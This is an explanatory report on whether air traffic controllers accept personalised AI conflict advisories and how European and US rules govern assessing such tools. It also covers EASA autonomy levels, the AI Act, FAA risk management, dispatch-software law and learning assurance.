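Competent controllers disagree because most conflicts have several workable solutions. When two aircraft at the same level and speed converge at right angles, international right-of-way rules say that the one with the other on its right must give way. According to Westin, many controllers disregard this rule and turn either aircraft behind the other, because the pair then needs little further monitoring. Some turn both aircraft slightly to share the detour. Turning one aircraft to pass in front of the other also works, but it adds miles and probably needs more monitoring.

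Hilburn, Westin and Borst tested whether controllers would accept software that solved conflicts exactly as they did. No such software existed, so the researchers imitated it with recordings of the controllers' own solutions. Sixteen experienced controllers, who worked en route in Ireland according to Leonardo Times, first solved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios. The researchers spent two weeks turning the recordings into advisories, and the same controllers then returned to work with what they believed was an automated aid.

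Half of the advisories replayed the controller's own solution to the same conflict. The others replayed a colleague's solution, which was different but also worked. The researchers had rotated the traffic and renamed the waypoints to disguise the repetition, and the controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
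| Advisories | 256 | 256 |
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average time to respond | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

Conformance clearly helped, but a mismatch in style can explain only some of the rejections. Controllers rejected 43% of their colleagues' solutions and 25% of their own. Software that imitated each controller perfectly might therefore lower the rejection rate from 43% to 25%, leaving more than half of the rejections.

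Traffic affected acceptance almost as much as perfect imitation did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones, although the advisories were no better in the busy scenarios. The researchers suspect that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice.

The researchers also varied whether the advisory lapsed or the software carried it out when the controller did nothing for 15 seconds. They found no difference, probably because controllers seldom let the time run out. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a veto works when the controller is too busy to respond.

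The simulation was simple, with all aircraft at one level and no wind, and traffic moved at four times its normal speed. The researchers also told the controllers that every advisory would solve the conflict. Any advice the controllers rejected was therefore workable, and the experiment could not show whether a familiar style also makes controllers accept unsafe advice.

### Bias against machines, or inconsistency

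Controllers may reject their own solutions because of source bias, a tendency to judge advice by who or what supplied it. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested this with five experienced controllers. They told the controllers in one session that the advice came from another controller, and in the other that it came from automation.

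The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, which left almost no rejections to compare. In questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer and the automated advice as riskier, although the solutions were identical. Controllers may well have a mild prejudice against machines, but this test cannot show that it caused the earlier rejections. Even a 95% acceptance rate can conceal disagreement, since some controllers reported accepting advisories they did not agree with. One had "no reason to distrust them".

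Inconsistency is the more likely cause. Fourteen controllers, nine of them trainees, solved the same right-angle conflict four times. Eleven made the same choice at least three times about whether to take the aircraft they were controlling behind the other or in front. This is weak evidence of consistency, because about nine would be expected to do so by chance. The stronger evidence is that ten controllers solved the conflict the same way all four times, by at least one of the researchers' four definitions of "the same way". For a choice between two options, the probability of that happening by chance is one in eight.

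The controllers were less consistent in the details, and only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. They also could not reliably describe their own habits. Seven consistently put aircraft A behind B, but when the researchers asked the controllers how they would solve the conflict, none said they would do that, and four said they would put B behind A.

By a rough calculation, inconsistency could explain about two thirds of the rejections. If a controller turns aircraft A three times out of four and aircraft B otherwise, a randomly chosen past solution matches what the controller would do today with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. The other 37.5% of replays look like somebody else's work. If the controller rejects 43% of these, the rate for colleagues' solutions, inconsistency alone produces a rejection rate of 16%, compared with the observed 25%. Controllers may have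 rejected some of the others because they had seen how their first solutions turned out and changed their minds.

### Personal, average and optimised advice

Attempts to repeat the benefit of conformance have had mixed results. The nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 advisories in their own style and 12 of 18 in another style, a difference that could easily be chance. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025), which covers 16 papers published from 2015 to 2024, concludes that personalisation tends to raise acceptance. In one study it describes, controllers liked advice in their own style best, but liked a compromise between their style and the shortest travel time nearly as much.

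The same survey compares how two controllers reacted to each other's solutions. One was highly consistent and accepted the other's solution only if it looked identical to their own. The other had less radar experience and sometimes adopted the colleague's solution because it seemed more efficient. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but conformance may matter most to experts with settled habits.

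MAHALO, a European research project, ran a larger test. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports results for 32 of the 34 controllers who took part in Italy and Sweden. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised software that gave them three kinds of advice. Personal advice followed the controller's own habits, and group advice followed those of the participants as a whole. Optimised advice came from a model trained by reinforcement learning to avoid a loss of separation with as little detour as possible.

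The researchers combined each of these with three levels of transparency. At the lowest level, the controller saw only a line showing the recommended heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict. The highest added a text explanation, including how far apart the aircraft would pass. Each controller worked through all nine combinations for two different conflicts.

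| Conflict | Distance planned by the optimised advice | Advice that controllers agreed with most |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, first | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised |
| Italy, second | 7.7 | No overall difference |
| Sweden, first | 10.7 | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, second | 10.5 | Personal and group |

In the first Italian conflict, controllers changed the planned distance by an average of 1.6 miles when the advice was meant to reflect their own solutions, and by only 0.5 miles when it was optimised. One reason may be that the personal advice did not match each controller's approach closely. The researchers had too little data to train a model for each controller, so they built the personal advice from patterns in six solutions per conflict, and most controllers had varied their solutions. Collecting enough data is difficult. Another team mentioned in the survey recorded more than 570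 conflict scenarios to model just two controllers, and those models could recommend only heading changes.

Preferred separation distance explained some of the variation. Controllers whose usual margin was closer to that of the optimised advice generally responded better. In the second Italian conflict, at the highest transparency, the typical controller in the half with closer margins kept the planned distance, while the typical controller in the other half changed it by 2.6 miles.

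This finding is plausible but tentative, because each half contained only seven or nine people. With seven measures, three levels of transparency and four conflicts, there are 84 possible comparisons, and about four would look significant by chance. Westin and colleagues report eleven significant differences, ten of them in the expected direction.

More transparency did not improve controllers' responses overall, but in the second Italian conflict its effect depended on the kind of advice. As the display became more detailed, agreement with group advice rose, while agreement with personal and optimised advice fell. This is probably because the text told controllers what distance the software was aiming for, so they could see whether it suited them. Westin and colleagues conclude that transparency should help controllers make an informed decision rather than get them to agree. By that standard,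 a display that leads a controller to reject ill-fitting advice has worked. But none of MAHALO's three kinds of advice was meant to be faulty, so the experiment cannot show whether the diagram or text would help a controller notice an unsafe turn.

JARVIS, the European trial described in the previous section, could add to this evidence because it tested eight controllers with both advice based on expert judgement and advice learned from controllers' decisions. When Unmanned Airspace reported on the trial, the organisers said it was too early to give results.

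### When controllers want an explanation

ARTIMATION, another European project, focused on how to display explanations. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) describes its one-hour simulation with 11 professional controllers and 10 students. One display showed only the software's solution. A second added a heat map of good and bad alternatives. A third presented the solution as a story, with a timeline, a less efficient alternative and suggestions for acting later.

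The professionals doubted that the visualisations would improve their performance, and the ARTIMATION project found transparency more useful for planning than for urgent work. According to Fennedy and colleagues, controllers in this and another study preferred the display with no explanation. ARTIMATION also tested explanations of predicted take-off delays, but controllers objected that the factors in them had little operational relevance. An explanation can therefore describe a model accurately without helping the reader.

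Fennedy and colleagues therefore began by asking why a controller would want an explanation at all. They interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries about an imaginary AI that recommends turning one aircraft and changing the level of another during peak traffic. The controllers considered 11 situations, including these:

| Situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
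| Writing a report afterwards | 8 of 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Learning from the AI | 6 |
| Disagreeing with the advice | 4 |
| Agreeing with the advice | 1, and only on request |

Demand for explanations was greatest for paperwork, which most of the eight participants ranked as least important, well below safety. Five saw no need for an explanation when they were unsure whether to trust the AI. One said that a person who distrusts the software will also doubt its explanations. During live traffic, some wanted a "Why?" button or a few keywords that they could switch off. The participants were predicting what they would want from a tool they had never used, and they might behave differently with a real one.

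Controllers' lack of interest in explanations when they agree with the software is understandable, since they already have a reason for the manoeuvre, but it is also a safety problem. A controller who presses "Why?" only when surprised will not press it when they and the software agree because both have overlooked the same aircraft.

Cocchioni and colleagues conclude from MAHALO and ARTIMATION that the benefits were highest with high conformance and low transparency, and that an effective system need not be transparent. But a controller who has to approve a particular turn cannot assume that the system is effective in that case. The researchers' guidelines also recommend giving advice before the controller has decided what to do. This probably helps acceptance, but making people decide first has reduced over-reliance in other experiments.

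An explanation is most likely to improve reliance if the controller can check it against something else. A controller can check "Climb blocked by traffic at 36,000 feet" by looking for the aircraft on the radar screen, but "Confidence 94%" gives them nothing to look for. Even a checkable explanation is limited because it usually draws on the same data as the advice. In their study of source bias, Westin and colleagues warn that a well-designed explanation can lead controllers to trust the automation while hiding its errors.

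### How controllers judge the tools they have

Controllers already decide every day how far to trust their tools, seldom by studying how the software works. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed controllers in two British operations rooms and trainees in simulators, and held discussions averaging about an hour with 12 controllers. One said that when an aircraft needed to climb, at least half of the potential conflicts a tool displayed "were never conflicts", and that the skill was in weeding those out. Another thought the tool was right 90% of the time and knew where to be careful from having been "caught out here before".

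Controllers also pass on this knowledge to others on their watch. Procter and Rouncefield call the result "trust contours", meaning that a controller trusts a tool more in some situations than in others and keeps revising the boundaries between them with experience.

This is much closer to correct reliance than a general willingness to accept advice is. If controllers know that a tool misjudges aircraft that climb slowly, they can accept its advice about level traffic quickly and check the slow climbers on the radar. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an imperfect tool can be useful as long as controllers can recognise when not to depend on it. Their evidence consists of observations and controllers' own accounts, which do not measure how accurate those judgements are, so the tool described as right 90% of the time may be better or worse than that.

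Controllers will find it harder to build up such knowledge of a new recommender. Its errors have to be frequent enough for controllers to meet them, similar enough to form a pattern, and stable over time. If the developer retrains the model every month, a weakness that everyone on the watch knows about may disappear, and another may appear in a situation where they have learned to trust the advice. Personalisation makes this harder still, because one controller's warning may not apply to a colleague whose software gives different advice for the same traffic.

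Personalised advice could also complicate teamwork. Controllers hand over sectors during a shift, and whoever takes over has to understand what the previous controller was doing. Westin acknowledges that an agency may therefore want to suppress individual differences rather than build software around them.

### Familiar advice and independent advice

Advice that copies a controller may win acceptance by giving up much of what makes a second opinion valuable. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

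1. Controllers accept advice more readily when it resembles their own solutions.
2. Software that learns to imitate controllers also learns their mistakes.
3. Controllers examine advice least when they already agree with it.
4. Personalised advice therefore gives the least protection against the mistakes its user is most likely to make.

The experiment with disguised solutions supports the first premise, although MAHALO shows it does not hold for every conflict. The second premise holds unless the developer removes the mistakes from the training data. Westin, Borst and Hilburn concede that conformance will sometimes reproduce human errors. A developer can easily find a recorded loss of separation, but a habit of leaving thin margins may go unnoticed for years because it usually works.

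The third premise has the weakest support. Controllers answered one second faster when the solution was their own, but they may have recognised good advice rather than skipped checking it. A more direct test would disguise a controller's own unsafe solution as an advisory in a simulator and compare how often that controller and others accept it.

Suppose a controller working alone would choose an unsafe solution in one conflict out of 1,000, and so would the software. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same conflict once in a million. If the software copies the controller so closely that it repeats half of the controller's mistakes, both will be wrong once in 2,000, or 500 times as often. Real tools would fall between these cases, because even software that doesn't copy controllers uses much of the same radar and weather data as they do.

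Supporters of conformance can reply that an independent opinion is useless if the controller ignores it. Suppose an independent tool offers a safe alternative every time the controller is about to make a mistake, and the controller accepts it 57% of the time. A personalised tool has earned more trust, so the controller might accept 75% of its corrections. But it can correct only the mistakes it does not share. If it shares a fraction *s* of them, it prevents more mistakes than the independent tool only when

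0.75 × (1 − *s*) > 0.57

This requires *s* to be less than 0.24, so the extra trust is worth having only if the software repeats fewer than about a quarter of the controller's mistakes. The threshold is only illustrative because the acceptance rates come from an experiment that included no unsafe solutions.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn suggest starting with highly conformal advice and making it less conformal as controllers come to trust the software, which could then gradually teach them better solutions. This might get a good tool through its first months, when controllers don't trust it enough to use it and so can't learn to trust it. But controllers who trust the software because it imitates them have little evidence that its later, different advice is good. Westin's thesis warns that conformal systems can influence trust regardless of how well they perform. An agency that used this approach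 would at least have to tell controllers when the advice changed.

### Two safe remedies for one conflict

A more modest proposal limits personalisation to style. The software first discards every manoeuvre that fails a safety standard common to all controllers, then puts each controller's preferred kind of manoeuvre at the top of the list. Imitating a controller's preferences therefore cannot add an unsafe option.

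The earlier example of aircraft A and B crossing at right angles provides a test. A is due to arrive second, and they will pass 2.8 miles apart if nobody acts. One controller likes to turn A behind B, and another likes to climb A by 1,000 feet, to a level that is free. Suppose the safety standard requires A and B to stay separated even if A's tailwind is 24 knots stronger than forecast.

| Remedy, if it begins at once | Closest distance as forecast | With the stronger tailwind |
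|---|---|---|
| Turn A 5 degrees | 5.2 miles | 4.0 miles |
| Turn A 10 degrees | 7.5 miles | 6.4 miles |
| Turn A 15 degrees | 9.8 miles | 8.8 miles |
| Climb A 1,000 feet | 1,000 feet vertically | 1,000 feet vertically |

The 10-degree turn and the climb both meet the safety standard, so the software can offer each controller the one they prefer. It can also offer a 15-degree turn to a controller who likes more room, which fits MAHALO's finding about separation distances. It will not suggest a 5-degree turn, even to a controller who habitually makes one, because that turn fails the standard. So far the proposal works, because the software follows controllers' preferences without copying the unsafe habit.

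Suppose a third aircraft, C, will cross A's path at the higher level. The software rules out the climb and recommends a turn instead. An explanation is worthwhile here because the controller who prefers climbing doesn't expect a turn. The controller can read "Climb blocked by C" in a second and see C on the radar screen.

The proposal fails if the software has no record of C's plans. Suppose the controller has just told C by radio to descend to that level but has not yet entered the instruction. The software treats the level as free and recommends the climb. The controller has momentarily forgotten C and was about to choose the climb anyway, and now sees the software recommend it. A tool that recommended the turn to every controller would have given this one a safe alternative and a reason to look again.

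A common safety standard can therefore filter out bad habits that the software can recognise, but it doesn't help when the software is missing relevant facts. Personalisation makes disagreement rarer in those cases. The software could show both remedies, with the controller's favourite first. In this conflict, A and B won't come within 5 miles of each other for more than four minutes, so the controller has time to compare the remedies. With 90 seconds left, a second option might only delay the instruction.

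## What the rules require before such a system is used

An air traffic agency in Europe or the United States has to assess the safety of a new recommender before controllers use it, as it would for a new radar. As of December 2026, neither place has binding aviation rules written for AI. European regulators have drafted some, and a White House memorandum sets general conditions for AI in federal agencies. A freight company can usually start using dispatch software the day it buys the software.

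These documents differ in legal force. Regulations bind the organisations they name. Official guidance describes the evidence a regulator expects, but an applicant may propose another way to satisfy the underlying rule. An industry standard is binding only if a regulator accepts it or a contract requires it.

### European rules on changes to air traffic systems

Regulation 2017/373 is the main binding rule for European air traffic agencies. It covers changes to the "functional system", which it defines as a "combination of procedures, human resources and equipment". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) repeats this definition in its guidance on AI. An agency that installs a recommender must therefore assess the controllers and their procedures along with the software.

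The agency first notifies its national authority. It then identifies the hazards, sets safety criteria, analyses the risks and decides what it will monitor after the change. The assessment must cover the switch from the old system to the new one, and planned degraded modes such as operating for an afternoon without the recommender. The agency must also document its argument that the change will meet the safety criteria and continue to meet them.

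The national authority chooses which changes to review, based on how severe the consequences could be and how likely the argument is to be complex or unfamiliar to the agency. A machine-learning tool for separating aircraft would rank high on both, at least the first time. If the authority decides to review a change, the agency cannot put it into service until the authority approves it.

Regulation 2023/1768 adds requirements for the equipment itself. Equipment that helps controllers keep aircraft apart needs a certificate from EASA, while equipment for managing traffic flow generally needs only a statement of compliance. Transitional arrangements still apply to some equipment.

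### How the AI Act reaches air traffic control

The main requirements of the EU's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of products covered by certain EU laws, and AI for a list of stand-alone uses such as recruitment. The list of uses includes safety components in road traffic management but does not mention air traffic. The list of laws includes the EU's main aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, but only for drones, and most of the Act does not apply directly even to them.

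The Act affects air traffic systems through Article 108, reprinted in *EU AI Act*. It requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components, including the rules for air traffic service providers and their equipment. Air traffic agencies have no new obligation until the Commission changes those rules, and the Commission can adapt the requirements because it only has to take them into account.

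Article 14, on human oversight, is the most important of these requirements for recommenders. Providers must design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions particularly for AI that gives recommendations.

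Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that making people aware of automation bias does little on its own to prevent it. A supplier might meet Article 14's awareness requirement with a warning in the manual and an hour of training, and controllers could still miss as many errors as before.

In July 2026 the European Union published a set of amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed the high-risk requirements. These now apply to stand-alone uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

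Air traffic agencies' obligations depend on the aviation rules, so neither date is a deadline for them. The Commission's duty under Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026, and the Omnibus extended it to seven more articles of the aviation law.

### EASA's levels and draft rules

EASA's current guidance, a concept paper from March 2024, classifies machine-learning systems by what they do and how much authority the person keeps. It builds on the four stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, but its levels are broader than their ten-level scale.

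| Level | What the software does | The person's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather or analyse information | Full | A camera system that reports whether a runway is clear |
| 1B | Helps the person decide | Full | An advisory that the controller judges and then speaks to the pilot |
| 2A | Decides or acts, but the person can check every decision and intervene in every action | Full | An advisory that the software sends to the cockpit when the controller clicks "accept" |
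| 2B | Takes some decisions itself and can reassign tasks in real time | Partial | Software that shares a sector with a controller |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and the person steps in after an alert | Limited | Software that flies a fleet of drones under one supervisor |

At level 3B nobody supervises the operation. The 2024 guidance sets objectives only for levels 1 and 2.

The boundary between 1B and 2A is unclear for recommenders. One passage allows software to carry out actions automatically at level 1, while another assigns automatic execution to level 2A even when a person made the decision. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt, so a tool that transmits an approved instruction should count as 2A.

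The level also stays the same throughout the system's use. CODA, the assistant that changes mode with the controller's workload, would be classified by its most autonomous mode, even if it only monitored for most of the day.

Level 2B probably demands the most of the controller, who has to be able to intervene in every action while the software makes some of the decisions. The two also have to maintain a shared picture of the traffic. A controller who mostly monitors may lose that picture, as Willems and Truitt found, and would then lack the awareness needed to use the authority that level 2B requires them to have.

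In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones.

On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposal for AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, as a draft for public comment. EASA presents it as a set of detailed specifications in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the proposal is also meant to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

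The proposal is still a draft and is not binding. It sets out a general framework, which a second proposal is meant to adapt to each area of aviation. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* lists the regulations EASA intends to amend, including 2017/373, the equipment rules and the rules on controllers' licences. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, EASA had not yet responded to them, and the second proposal, planned for 2026, had not appeared.

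EASA's proposal would also leave out many of the recommenders that researchers are testing. It covers levels 1 and 2, and only supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. It would therefore cover a network trained to imitate recorded controller decisions, but not MAHALO's reinforcement-learning model or the rule-based AWARE prototype.

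EASA released a draft of its next concept paper in June 2026, adding reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and level 3 (EASA, 2026). The consultation ended on 12 August. Regulation 2017/373 already applies to all these designs, so an agency that chose reinforcement learning would have to meet the same legal requirements as any other, with less official guidance.

### American requirements

The FAA both regulates aviation and provides air traffic control. Its Air Traffic Organization runs that service, and a separate FAA office oversees the service's safety. Internal FAA orders require the Air Traffic Organization to carry out safety risk management before making a change that could affect safety.

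A panel of specialists describes the change and lists what could go wrong. For each hazard, it estimates the severity and likelihood of the worst credible outcome, which together give a low, medium or high risk. If a single failure could cause a catastrophic outcome, the risk counts as high even when that outcome is extremely improbable. The organisation must not accept a high risk, so it has to find measures that reduce it, and the oversight office has to approve them. Managers sign for the risk that remains, and the organisation monitors whether the measures work.

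The FAA must also follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It sets conditions for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so a controller's oversight does not by itself exempt the FAA from the conditions.

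The memorandum's list of presumed high-impact uses includes "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit", as lawmakers noted in their October letter about SMART (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). For these uses, an agency must test the AI before deployment, write an impact assessment and have it independently reviewed, and train the operators. It must also monitor the AI in use and provide for human intervention. If the agency decides that a listed use is not high-impact, it must put that decision in writing.

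Pilot programmes of limited scale and duration can be exempt from the memorandum's requirements. The exemption might cover a trial around one city, but is unlikely to cover a tool used nationwide. The memorandum is government policy rather than a statute, and it gives airlines and passengers no right to sue an agency that ignores it.

Two other American documents offer guidance, but neither is an approval requirement. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from 2024, sets out principles for future work. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. It also advises against personifying AI and treats AI as a tool for which people are responsible. EASA's term "human-AI teaming" suggests a teammate instead, although both agencies want a person to remain accountable. In 2025 Smith, Roth, Sarter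 and colleagues wrote human-factors guidance for AI in FAA systems.

### The unfinished industry standard

Suppliers in Europe and the United States are waiting for a joint standard on developing and assuring aviation systems that use machine learning. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, formed a committee in 2019 to prepare it. EUROCAE's number for the standard is ED-324, and SAE's is ARP6983.

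Conventional software assurance traces each part of a program to a written requirement. This does not work for a neural network, because nobody writes a requirement for each weight, and the network's behaviour depends on its training data. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US report from June 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems confidently.

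EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft of the standard in August 2025. Slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives 31 December 2026 and still lists the standard as a draft. A companion report on human factors has the same target date, and one on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. Even after publication, a supplier will need to know whether EASA or the FAA accepts the standard as a way to comply with its rules.

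### A conflict recommender under both systems

Suppose a supplier trains a neural network on recorded controller decisions, freezes it, and offers it to a European agency and to the FAA. The network recommends one manoeuvre for each conflict up to eight minutes ahead, and the controller gives the pilot the instruction by voice.

In Europe, the tool is at level 1B. The supplier would probably need an EASA certificate because the tool supports separation. There are no binding specifications for machine learning, so the supplier and EASA would have to agree on what evidence is sufficient. The natural starting point would be the concept paper, which asks applicants to define the conditions in which the system will operate, describe scenarios in which it performs poorly, and involve its future users in design and testing.

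The agency then notifies its national authority and assesses the whole change. As with aircraft C in the earlier example, the tool might recommend a level that the controller has already assigned but not yet entered. Training the network further cannot remove this hazard, but the agency could require controllers to enter each instruction before speaking it. The assessment would then have to cover that procedure too, including the seconds it adds when a conflict is close.

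If the authority reviews and approves the change, the agency still has to train its controllers before they use the tool. Once the tool is in use, the agency monitors it against the criteria it set in the assessment.

In the United States, a safety panel would consider the same hazard. The worst credible outcome is a collision, so the severity is catastrophic. The panel could count the controller's check and the separate conflict alert as safeguards, but it would need evidence of how often each works and whether a single failure could make both ineffective. If the initial risk was high, the oversight office would have to approve the measures to reduce it.

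M-25-21 presumes this category of tool to be high-impact, so the FAA would also need the tests, the impact assessment and the training. The last step would normally be an in-service decision, in which the FAA formally accepts a new system for operational use.

Neither the European nor the American rules prescribe what share of unsafe advisories controllers must catch. The European agency has to justify its own safety criteria, and the American panel has to justify its own estimates. Two agencies could therefore approve the same tool based on quite different assumptions about the controller using it.

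### The same supplier's tool for traffic managers

Now suppose the supplier sells a version that only recommends reroutes and delays to traffic managers, hours ahead. Several requirements become lighter.

| Requirement | Advice to controllers on conflicts | Advice to traffic managers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA level | 1B | 1B |
| European equipment rules | Certificate | Statement of compliance |
| Assessment under Regulation 2017/373 | Full safety assessment | Depends on which organisation makes the change |
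| "Safety component" in the AI Act's sense | Yes | Only if it has a safety purpose or its failure would endanger people or property |
| FAA safety risk management | Required, with a possible collision as the worst outcome | Required if the change could affect safety, probably with less severe outcomes |
| M-25-21 | Presumed high-impact | Presumed high-impact unless the agency decides otherwise in writing |

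The EASA level stays the same because it measures how the software and the person divide the work. EASA considers the severity of a failure separately.

Under Regulation 2017/373, the evidence required for a change depends on who makes it. A provider of air traffic services has to show that the change is acceptably safe. An organisation that provides only flow management has to show that its service will behave as specified, and the air traffic provider that relies on it has to judge what this means for safety.

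The AI Act's definition of a safety component will matter once the Commission writes its aviation rules. The Omnibus excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as "performance optimisation" or "service efficiency". Under the recitals, which explain the law, the provider's stated purpose decides whether a system has a safety function. A supplier that markets its tool as a way to cut delays could therefore argue that the tool is not a safety component. That argument would be harder to make for a tool like SMART, which the FAA's fact sheet links to safety.

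Careful marketing alone does not keep a system outside the definition, however, because the definition also includes any component whose failure would endanger people or property. A single bad reroute would rarely do so, but a faulty forecast that overloaded several neighbouring sectors at once might leave nowhere else to send the traffic.

### Dispatch software

No European or American authority has to approve a truck-routing program or a courier-assignment algorithm before a company uses it. The law mostly regulates what happens on the road and, increasingly in Europe, how companies use the software to manage workers.

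EU rules limit truck drivers to 9 hours of driving a day, or 10 hours on at most two days a week. Software that checks each day separately could schedule three 9.5-hour days in one week, which breaks the weekly rule even though each day is legal by itself. The transport company must organise the work so that drivers can comply, and it can be liable for their violations. Customers and freight forwarders must also ensure that the schedules they agree with the company respect the limits.

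American carriers may not require or allow drivers to exceed the legal hours. Carriers, shippers and brokers also may not pressure a driver into doing so by threatening to withhold work. If a driver objects that a load cannot arrive legally on time, and the broker's software sends back a message threatening to cut off future offers, the broker may be breaking the law. But officials would not have examined the software beforehand, and they would learn of the violation only through a complaint or an inspection.

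The AI Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes AI that allocates tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour or personal traits. In the earlier example of the two couriers, software that compares only how far Ana and Ben are from each order is outside this provision. If it also favours Ana because she has turned down fewer orders this month, it is using her behaviour to allocate work and is probably high-risk. The list also includes software that monitors and evaluates workers' performance.

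From 2 December 2027, Article 14 will apply directly to such software. Employers will have to inform workers before using it and assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. The provider will normally assess its own compliance, so even high-risk dispatch software will not need a regulator's approval.

Systems put on the market before that date are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly. According to the recitals, the exemption covers later copies of the same type and model. A company could therefore launch a dispatch program in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged, but software that the provider often retrains or redesigns may lose the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

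Companies that provide or use AI, whatever its risk, must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but since the Omnibus they do not have to guarantee any particular level of it. A freight company could probably meet this duty with basic training for its dispatchers.

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for couriers and drivers who get their work through a digital platform, whether or not they are employees. It covers automated systems that make or support decisions about who gets which assignments. Platforms must tell workers about these systems and evaluate their effects at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. The people who oversee the systems must have the authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

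These duties concern fairness and working conditions more than route quality, and they generally do not cover a trucking company that simply employs its own drivers. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Because a directive binds governments rather than companies, couriers in a country that missed the deadline will mostly have to wait for the national law before they can hold a platform to these duties.

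## How safety can be shown for the software and the person together

An agency that wants its controllers to use a conflict recommender has to argue that their sectors will be acceptably safe with it. A safety argument consists of claims, the evidence for them, and the assumptions they depend on. EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001), an early European requirement for such arguments, covers people and procedures as well as equipment. It defines an assumption as a statement "offered without proof".

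Suppose the agency claims that unsafe advice will seldom lead to a loss of separation. It could divide the claim into three parts.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 advisory in 10,000 is unsafe | Tests on recorded and simulated traffic | Traffic in service resembles traffic in the tests |
| The controller rejects at least 90% of unsafe advisories | Simulator sessions with planted errors | Controllers check as carefully at work as in the simulator |
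| A separate alert gives warning of most conflicts that remain | The alert's record in service | The alert does not depend on the same faulty data |

An agency needs evidence for the second row, because writing only that "the controller will catch it" assumes the claim is true. If controllers catch 50% of unsafe advisories instead of 90%, five times as many get through. In the experiments on imperfect conflict aids, controllers detected 50% of conflicts or fewer.

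In its 2024 guidance, EASA distinguishes acceptable reliance from over-reliance by whether the person can still oversee the system. It expects developers to verify through testing that users can do so.

### Learning assurance

Evidence for the first row comes largely from learning assurance. This is EASA's term for the planned work that gives confidence that a developer has found and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the resulting model works well enough on data it has not seen.

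The developer first defines the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the model is supposed to work. For a conflict recommender, these might include altitude, wind, the number of aircraft and their equipment. One limit can depend on another. The domain might allow 25 aircraft in a sector in clear weather but only 15 when storms block some routes.

The developer then sets requirements for the data, including its accuracy, its origin, the quality of its labels and how well it covers the domain. The test data must also be sufficiently independent of the training data. This is easy to get wrong with radar records, because two snapshots taken six seconds apart are almost identical. If a developer assigns snapshots to training and testing at random, the test set will contain near-copies of the training examples. Taking the two sets from different days avoids this.

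EASA also asks for a limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error rate in development and in service. One formula from statistical learning theory gives

gap < √[(*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *N*]

where *N* is the number of training examples, *d* measures the complexity of the type of model, and *δ* is the accepted probability that the limit is wrong. With a million examples, *d* = 1,000 and *δ* = 5%, the gap could be as large as 8.7 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 2.2 trillion examples. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose to be useful for large neural networks, and allows developers to base the limit on a large separate test set instead. If a model makes no errors in 30,000 independent test situations, its error rate in similar situations is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

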